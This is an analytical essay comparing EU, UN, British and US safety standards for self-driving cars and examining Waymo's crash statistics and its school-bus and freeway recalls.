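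Manufacturers set their own acceptance criterion. They must take into account any available accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an "indicative" figure of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours. The Commission based this figure on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the resulting risk is not unreasonable.

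Road statistics usually count deaths per mile, so a comparison requires an assumption about average speed. At the American rate that Koopman and Widen used, one death per 74 million miles, and an average of 25 mph, human driving causes:

25 ÷ 74,000,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour

The EU figure is about 3.4 times stricter than that. Much of the gap may simply reflect safer European roads, since the Commission started from European data. The gap also depends heavily on speed:

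| Average speed | Miles per death at the EU figure | Compared with one death per 74 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 100 million | 1.4 times as safe |
| 25 mph | 250 million | 3.4 times as safe |
| 50 mph | 500 million | 6.8 times as safe |

A limit per hour is thus most lenient, per mile, for slow vehicles in crowded streets, where there are the most pedestrians to hit.

British aviation regulators' limit for all of an aircraft's systems combined was also 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, but it isn't equivalent to the EU limit, because one aircraft accident can kill hundreds of people. The EU figure is just as hard to verify by operating the vehicle. Showing it with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. The EU has allowed most of these vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year, according to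 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). If 1,500 cars each ran for ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

The evidence therefore has to come mainly from the manufacturer's documents and the approval authority's checks. The manufacturer submits a hazard analysis, its validation plans and results, and a description of the design's safeguards. The authority makes spot checks, runs or witnesses tests, and audits the company's safety management. If the authority is satisfied, the residual risk counts under the regulation as acceptable for the vehicle to enter service, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety after that.

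The European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit organization, asked for a stricter criterion, under which manufacturers would use recent accident data for the particular area and service and improve on that record, so that automated driving would not "merely continue the status quo on our roads". It also warned that safety could get worse if a company used old national data on a mixture of vehicles to set a limit for, say, parking. The footnote's figure also comes from a mixture of vehicles.

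### Requirements for particular situations

As well as a good average, the EU regulation requires the manufacturer to show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the car does not increase the risk to its occupants or other road users. The imaginary Fleet A, which saved passengers but killed more pedestrians, would probably fail in the scenarios where pedestrians cross the road. The scenario requirement is hard to verify, though. If a manufacturer divided 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour equally among 100 scenarios, each would have a limit of 10<sup>−9</sup>, and the car would have to drive for three billion hours to demonstrate that it met any one of these limits.

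The regulation sets exact requirements for some scenarios. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h could therefore meet this requirement and still be going 30 km/h when it hit a child who ran out from behind a van, although another provision calls for anticipatory driving around hidden pedestrians. Uber's car in Tempe was going about 71 km/h, too fast for the strict rule to apply. However, the regulation's sample list of events includes pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a case Uber's software had not allowed for.

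When someone moves into the car's path from the side, the regulation calculates how much warning the car needs. For a car whose passengers wear seat belts, the minimum time to collision in seconds works out as:

v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 2

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 m/s² is the assumed braking, 0.1 seconds is the time the car takes to start braking, and 0.3 seconds is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The car must avoid the collision if it has more warning than this and the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before moving in. The regulation does not require this when there is less warning, because the car may be unable to avoid the collision.

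This is a measurable version of the line between avoidable and irreducible failures. It would excuse the first impact in the Cruise crash in San Francisco, although the Commission presumably did not have people thrown by other cars in mind. At about 19 mph the robotaxi needed roughly 0.95 seconds, and the woman landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The regulation is less clear about the dragging. After a collision the car must aim to stop, and also to perform a manoeuvre that brings it to a standstill in the safest possible place. Cruise could have argued that pulling over was such a manoeuvre. It would have been up to the people who wrote and reviewed the hazard analysis to consider whether someone might be under the car.

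The EU does demand zero collisions in one setting, automated parking. The 2026 amendment, which starts to lift the limit of 1,500 vehicles for cars that park themselves, requires such a car to "avoid all collisions" with people or obstacles in its path. The top speed is 30 km/h, but the manufacturer has to choose a speed that suits the car park. With the braking figures above, a car could stop for someone who steps out from behind a pillar 3 m ahead only if it were travelling at about 17 km/h or less. Driving that slowly causes little delay in a car park but would be impractical on most roads.

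The EU's AI Act of 2024 states the same idea more generally. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider has the duty to manage the risk, but the wording doesn't specify who judges whether it is acceptable. The Act leaves vehicles to type-approval law, so Article 9 doesn't apply directly to cars, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules under that law.

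### The UN rules: a safety case without a threshold

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two closely related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement whose members include the United States, and each member government decides how much of the regulation to adopt.

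Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Entry into force was expected to take about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, and officials appear confident that this won't happen. The secretary of the working party that drafted the texts expects entry into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and a new group met in October to discuss how to apply the rules.

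Both texts require an automated car to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They contain no equivalent of the EU's 10<sup>−7</sup>. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that they rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on how the manufacturer manages safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The law firm Sidley describes the main requirements in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026):

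- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer must manage safety from development until after deployment, with periodic independent audits inside and outside the company. Uber's self-driving division, which had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager in 2018, would have had little to show an auditor.
- **Credible tests.** The manufacturer must test on tracks, on real roads and in simulation, and show how far the simulator's results can be trusted. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests.
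- **Safety case.** The manufacturer's safety case must show that the residual risk is below the level that counts as unreasonable.
- **Monitoring after launch.** The manufacturer must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. The car must also record safety data in a standard format that others can retrieve.

These requirements are much stricter than a promise to collect evidence after launch. They also cover some of the failures in Tempe. For instance, when a car can't avoid a collision, it must aim to make it less severe. Uber had programmed its cars not to brake hard in that situation.

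Another provision states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Read literally, it prohibits an outcome that no manufacturer can rule out, much like the German wording that Nolte and colleagues criticized. The safety case only has to show the absence of unreasonable risk, so approval authorities will have to interpret the two provisions together.

Monitoring after launch would be more useful if it gave warning before anyone got hurt. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), tested possible warning signs on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This is encouraging, but recognizing a crash in recorded data is easier than predicting how often a new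 fleet will crash.

Work on the next version has begun. Japan wants to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. After a crash, investigators may be unable to reproduce what such a model did or find the cause. An advocacy group, Sentient Futures, proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the matter further. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

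### How a manufacturer may interpret the human driver

The UN rules contain no number, so what they require depends largely on who counts as a competent and careful driver. Officials are writing guidance on such questions. A version went to the UN forum in November 2026, which could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

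In May, Britain proposed that the guidance should ask manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the benchmark (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). It named two broad approaches: comparing the car with a reference driver, such as a mathematical model of a good driver's reactions, or checking for behaviours that a good driver would show. Under a revised proposal, summarized in the same document, manufacturers may combine approaches, none is presumed better than another, and manufacturers that use data on real drivers should select and process it appropriately.

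The choice of reference driver can decide whether a crash counts against the car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 28 m ahead of a car that is travelling at 30 mph and can brake at 7 m/s². A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops within 23 m, before reaching the pedestrian. One who takes 1.5 seconds needs 33 m and hits the pedestrian at about 19 mph. A robotaxi that hit the pedestrian at 15 mph would do worse than the first driver and better than the second. Both reaction times are defensible for a person, so a manufacturer that picks the slower one is making a value judgement about whom the car has to protect, even if the safety case presents it as a technical parameter.

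The American consumer organization Consumer Reports (2026) raised this problem when US officials asked for comments on the draft. It supported the benchmark in principle but considered it insufficient without objective criteria for measuring equivalence. It also argued that a safety case without meaningful independent evaluation could become a "documentation exercise".

The argument against a fixed reference driver is that experience with these cars is still limited. The same reference driver might suit a taxi in a dense city but be meaningless for a truck on a motorway, and manufacturers would design their cars to beat it. Requiring each company to explain its choice leaves room for better methods. But this works only if approval authorities are willing to reject weak explanations, and authorities in different countries reject the same ones. Otherwise a manufacturer could seek approval in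 the most lenient country, since countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognize one another's approvals.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

In 2022 the Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, set out three possible standards. A self-driving car could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed on how much safer. The Commissions concluded that ministers should choose. When the government at the time proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

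Parliament partly settled the question in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorized cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the cars than without them. Before a car may drive itself, the transport secretary must decide whether it can do so "safely and legally", with particular regard to the principles. The minister must also report every year on how the cars perform.

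The draft principles appeared in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles*. The paper says it is "unrealistic to expect that AVs will have zero collisions", partly because the cars will bring risks that human drivers do not. Manufacturers must still produce evidence of safety. A car needs technical approval, which will include the UN requirements for a safety case and an audited safety management system, and then a separate authorization to drive itself.

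The draft defines the standard mainly by how a car behaves. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. This matches how people in the British workshops described good driving, and examiners can test such behaviour before launch. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already helped adapt the examiners' framework for automated cars.

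The government assumes that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This assumption is the weakest part of the approach. An examiner can infer a good deal about a learner in under an hour, because people who drive competently in ordinary traffic also know not to drive off with someone under the car. Cruise's robotaxi could have passed many such tests without anyone discovering how it would behave after a collision. The draft's list of behaviours therefore depends on the safety case to cover rare events.

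Some respondents wanted a number, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government declined because small early fleets could not produce enough data, collision records are incomplete in some police areas, and nobody knows a car's collision record at the time of authorization. These are good reasons not to make a number the condition for launch, and they are consistent with RAND's calculations, but they are weaker reasons for having no number afterwards, when the minister has to judge each year whether the fleet is as safe as it should be.

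Two of the principles address problems with positive risk balance. One requires any comparison with human drivers to use similar locations and circumstances, and drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The other rules out "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A minister could plausibly call Fleet A's extra pedestrian deaths proportionate, given how many lives it saved overall. Elsewhere the paper is stricter, saying that safety improvements should not come at the expense of any group.

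### Why Britain declined a higher standard

The Act would let ministers set a standard higher than the careful and competent driver. The consultation paper gives three main reasons for not doing so: nobody has defined a higher standard, it would add to the requirements in the UN rules, and it would probably delay the cars and the safety benefits the government expects from them. As evidence for those benefits, the paper cites Waymo's crash record in the United States, but notes that other companies' records may differ.

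The first reason isn't convincing, since the paper also says that "no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged" from the evidence it collected. If a list of behaviours can define that standard, it could define a higher one too. The paper mentions some candidates. One workshop suggestion was the advanced driving exam. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, for one type of lane-keeping system.

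The appeal to the UN rules is also partly circular, because the British and UN texts each rely on the other to define how good the driver has to be. Britain declines to go beyond the UN standard, but it also proposed the guidance that would leave manufacturers to explain what that standard means.

The argument about delay is the same as RAND's and deserves to be taken seriously. But the paper does not estimate the delay or the number of lives at stake, so a reader can't tell whether the harm from delay would outweigh the benefit of safer cars. The surveys also suggest that a higher standard might persuade more people to use the cars.

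The government had asked for evidence in 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organizations. According to its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles*, the organizations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven manufacturers or developers, but no universities or disability groups. Of the 53 respondents who answered a question about using the principles before deployment, 45% agreed with the government's approach, 23% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

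Critics said the government relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and compared this unfavourably with how Britain licenses drivers and regulates medicines. Others thought a human benchmark was unambitious, since the public expects much more of railways and airlines than of drivers. Some found "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to apply. One respondent said early deployment might increase collisions and the government should acknowledge this openly.

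A few respondents proposed judging cars before launch by whether the developer followed good design, testing and engineering practices, and comparing them with human drivers only later, as data accumulated. Aviation treats software in much the same way. The proposal would avoid claims that nobody can support at launch, but the government would still need to decide what record justifies withdrawing an authorization.

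### Self-certification in the United States

American law also defines vehicle safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA steps in afterwards through investigations and recalls. By law those standards must be specific and objective, and Sidley notes that no federal regulation yet covers the automated driving system itself. A company can therefore certify a robotaxi's brakes and lights without certifying how well the computer drives. For a car without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's robotaxi or Tesla's Cybercab, the company must either certify that the car meets standards written for vehicles with human drivers or get an exemption. Consumer Reports wants these exemptions to be limited and based on evidence, because a general claim of overall safety is harder to enforce than a specific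 standard.

US officials helped write the global regulation and supported it, but their support does not change American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), a country that supports such a regulation is expected to start the process of adopting it, and to explain in writing if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until July 2027.

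Self-certification lets companies launch quickly and lets officials concentrate on problems that have appeared. But it relies on officials learning about those problems, and NHTSA has modified its incident reporting requirements to reduce the burden on companies. Consumer Reports wants more detail, including the number of miles driven, because a crash count means little without the mileage.

### Target, assurance and who decides

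The four systems differ more in the evidence they require than in how safe they say a car should be:

| | Safety target | Evidence before launch | Who judges what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | No more risk than human driving in the same conditions, overall and in each scenario | Safety documents, audits and tests, reviewed by an approval authority | The Commission sets the comparison, the manufacturer proposes a criterion and the authority accepts or rejects it |
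| UN rules | At least a competent and careful driver | An audited safety management system, credible tests and a safety case | The manufacturer interprets the benchmark, and national authorities review its reasoning |
| British Act and draft | At least a careful and competent driver | The UN requirements and a separate decision on whether the car drives safely and legally | Parliament set the minimum, and the transport secretary sets the standard and authorizes each type of car |
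| United States | No unreasonable risk, with no federal standard for automated driving itself | The manufacturer's own certification that it meets general vehicle standards | The manufacturer before launch, and NHTSA afterwards |

The EU, the UN and Britain all reject zero risk as a general condition for approval, but none uses this as a reason to ask manufacturers for less evidence. Only the American system lets a company launch without an outside federal check on how the car drives. This provides weaker assurance, but it follows from how the US has long regulated ordinary cars, not from any claim about perfection.

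However, none of the limits comes with a confidence level. The EU's form for manufacturers has an entry for the uncertainty of their results, but the footnote with the 10<sup>−7</sup> figure sets no minimum confidence. At 67% confidence, the level in ISO 21448's worked example, a manufacturer could support that figure with about 11 million hours without a death, instead of the 30 million needed at 95%. If an authority accepted the lower level, the assurance would be much weaker even though the regulation had not changed.

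## Waymo: a low crash rate and repeated recalls

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes how far its cars drive, so its record is the best test of the "no perfect system" argument. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. But since 2025 the cars have driven past stopped school buses and into closed roadworks, and they continued to do so after Waymo took corrective action.

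### How the comparison works

Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that NHTSA requires from companies running automated cars. It calculates the human crash rate from police reports and official estimates of miles driven, limited to passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same types of road. It leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven relatively little, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. On this measure, human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor benchmark.

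These are the totals for the whole distance. The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
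| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company reports each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate is fairly compared with the rate of crashed human-driven vehicles. Nationally, there are 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the lower number would make robotaxis look about 75% worse relative to human drivers than they are.

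Waymo also adjusts human drivers' injury crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of these crashes are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the rate for serious crashes.

The method comes from Waymo's peer-reviewed research. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) sorted crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types and compared each with a human rate built from police reports and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That pattern has continued, with Waymo's cars having 15 intersection crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of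 Waymo's injury crashes. Frequent braking for no reason would probably raise the number of rear-end crashes, but that number is still about half what would be expected of human drivers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reaches a compatible result without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. According to Waymo's figures, intersection crashes make up 39% of injury crashes for human drivers but 8% for its cars. This method can include companies that keep their mileage secret, but it cannot measure how often their cars crash.

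The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also checked the rates independently, using crash reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, then judged that a person would normally have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

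The institute's results vary by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The results also depend on the researchers' judgement of what people report. Still, the injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. The institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and said the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

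Some objections to average crash rates are weaker for Waymo. Its cars are newer than most, which could make the software look safer than it is. But in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, they had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92% fewer than human-driven cars in general. Taxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people inside to hurt, but the reduction in crashes that set off an airbag was as large as the reduction in injury crashes. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, but if sober drivers had a quarter fewer serious crashes than average, Waymo would still have 93% fewer than they do.

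Pooling the miles is a more serious limitation. The total combines many software releases, so it describes the current one only indirectly.

### Three serious crashes

The 95% figure comes from very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%, so:

expected = 55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58

observed = 58 − 55 = 3

If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.62 and 8.8 (the exact 95% Poisson interval). Dividing both ends by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, or **85% to 99% fewer serious crashes**. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement. However, the interval accounts only for chance, not for any error in the benchmark.

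The crash counts for individual cities are too small to show much. Two of the three crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. Waymo reports a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none.

The count of three serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo includes a crash only once a police report confirms the injury, and those reports can arrive late. Waymo's earlier results, through December 2025, showed 35 fewer serious crashes and a 92% reduction, which also works out to three crashes. The total therefore did not change over the next six months, when human drivers would have had about 20 more. Late reports may be part of the reason. In June 2026, for example, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital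 with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If three more cases were confirmed, the reduction would be 90%.

### What the data show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American rate as about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean three or four deaths over 271 million miles.

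At least two crashes involving Waymo's cars in that period were fatal. One was in San Francisco in January 2025, and NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Another was in Tempe that September. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a hit-and-run driver then struck and killed the rider. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, so the Tempe death counts even though another driver caused it.

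With two fatal crashes, the 95% interval runs from less than a tenth of the expected number to about twice that number. The comparison is rough because the national rate counts deaths rather than vehicles and includes freeways and country roads. Even so, the interval is too wide to tell yet from deaths alone whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

Other evidence suggests that deaths are also rarer. A fleet with a twentieth of the serious crashes is unlikely to have just as many deaths, although rare and terrible failures could in principle produce that result. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo designed and ran these tests itself.

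### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo does not treat its crash record as proof that its cars are safe enough. It makes that claim for each new release before deployment, using twelve acceptance criteria that Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out:

| Criterion | What the company examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, each against a risk target |
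| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the service, and what would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How it handles conflicts that others cause, compared with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
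| Impeded progress | How often the cars stop, crawl or get stranded in the way of others |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and how often the cars break priority rules per mile or per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
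| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service, and whether to suspend some or all of it |

Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, argue that no single criterion is sufficient. A low predicted crash rate could hide a rare situation that the software handles very badly, while a car that drives with perfect courtesy might still stop suddenly near fast traffic. They want cars judged by both average outcomes and behaviour in particular events, and call choosing between the two a "false choice". Waymo's position is therefore fairly close to that of Koopman and Widen, who treat a good average as only one condition among several.

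Approval also sets how far the fleet may drive, in which cities, and how gradually the new software reaches the cars. Specialists write a report on each criterion, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo has suspended or restricted service over single events.

This is far more than Uber had in 2018. But the people who set the targets, judge the evidence, approve the release, and write and review the safety case all work for Waymo. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. An outsider can't tell from it, for instance, how many illegally passed school buses the target for road-rule violations would allow. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company checks its predictions against its crash record after release. That works for crashes, but the record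 doesn't include cars that illegally pass a school bus without hitting anyone.

### The school buses

Drivers have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Austin's school district then documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at the usual pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

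Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles with a software defect that could make them slow or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. Waymo told NHTSA that every affected car had received the corrected software by 17 November, a week before Topka's email.

The violations continued. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs one of them. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was loading children on the other side of the road. Three human drivers went past the bus. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver went past, and then an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, and another driver followed it. Nobody was hurt. Two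 days later, a Waymo passed a bus on a route for children with special needs.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, since the NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. The remote agent's answer was certainly wrong, but remote assistance is part of the service Waymo runs, and Waymo's own criteria cover it. A tired or hurried agent will sometimes misread a camera image, just as an operator in a test car will sometimes look away, yet Waymo let one mistaken answer override a car that had already stopped for the right reason.

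On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its earlier investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the fix was complete. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the total is hidden in the public filing, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

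The fix may have helped even though most of the violations came after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20 violations in the three months of school before the fix and 25 in the eight months after it, while the fleet's monthly mileage doubled. The rate per mile would have fallen by 77%. That would be real progress, but a defect that the company had reported as fixed would still be causing violations.

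It is also hard to compare the cars with human drivers. Austin's school district has recorded thousands of illegal passes of stopped school buses in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers, and School Bus Fleet attributes more than 20 to Waymo. If the total were 5,000, 20 would be 0.4%. To judge that share, we would need to know how much of the driving near stopped school buses Waymo does, and there is no published figure for that.

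Checking such a fix takes much less driving than measuring a death rate. If 19 violations took about three months to accumulate, and conditions stayed the same, one month without any would show with 95% confidence that the rate had at least halved. Five months without any would show a 90% fall. Engineers can also test the behaviour on a closed course with a real bus. Waymo worked with the Austin district on tests of how the buses' lights and stop arms appear in different conditions, but it was still describing this work after the January incidents, several weeks after it filed the recall.

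### Construction zones and freeways

Waymo also had trouble with roadworks after issuing a recall over construction zones in June 2026. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

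California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, three years after suspending Cruise's permits. The ban covers both passenger service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo replied that nobody had crashed or been hurt in the Route 101 incident (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

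Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, three of which were outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Two more recalls followed in late November, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The cars had entered closed lanes 11 times. On 28 November, the freeway problem still had no final fix, and the cars were staying off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway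 Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

The vehicle counts differ because they describe different groups. The school-bus recall covered the 3,067 cars that had Waymo's fifth-generation driving system in December 2025. The recall query covers 2,895, probably because some of those cars have since left service. The figure of 4,488 is the size of the whole driverless fleet a year later, which presumably includes newer models.

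Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, so its 95% figure cannot resolve the DMV's concern. Fewer injuries on city streets are good evidence about driving there, but they are little help in predicting what happens when a car meets a road crew at 65 mph.

### Does the average excuse the violations?

Someone who looks mainly at the totals can read these recalls as a system correcting itself while it saves lives. When Waymo or a regulator finds a problem, a software update changes how thousands of cars drive, which isn't possible with human drivers. The freeway pause outside California also fits the co-chief executive's claim that the company slows down over safety problems.

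This reading is right about the stakes. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. Going by the benchmarks, human drivers would have had about 50 more injury crashes a month over the same distance, three or four of them serious. Grounding the whole fleet until every known defect was fixed would probably get more people hurt. Waymo cites RAND's study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology, but adds that it must first show an absence of unreasonable risk.

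The word "correcting" is the weak point, because a recall corrects a problem only if it works. Most of the school-bus incidents that NHTSA identified came after the remedy, and the cars also kept entering construction zones after earlier action. In both cases an outside agency had to step in again.

Critics can reasonably hold that repeated breaches of a specific duty are unacceptable even if the overall crash rate is low. A child who steps out in front of a stopped bus relies on every driver to stop, and a lower crash rate at intersections doesn't make that crossing safer. The fact that nobody has been hit isn't very reassuring either. If one illegal pass in a thousand hit a child (an invented figure), a fleet could make 50 illegal passes and still have about a 95% chance of hitting nobody.

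The critics are also right to call a failed fix a failure of assurance. Waymo said the remedy was complete, but its evidence for that was evidently not good enough. This matters beyond school buses because outsiders have to take much of Waymo's safety case on trust. Although the crash record supports that trust, the failed remedy weakens it, particularly for behaviour that crash statistics don't capture.

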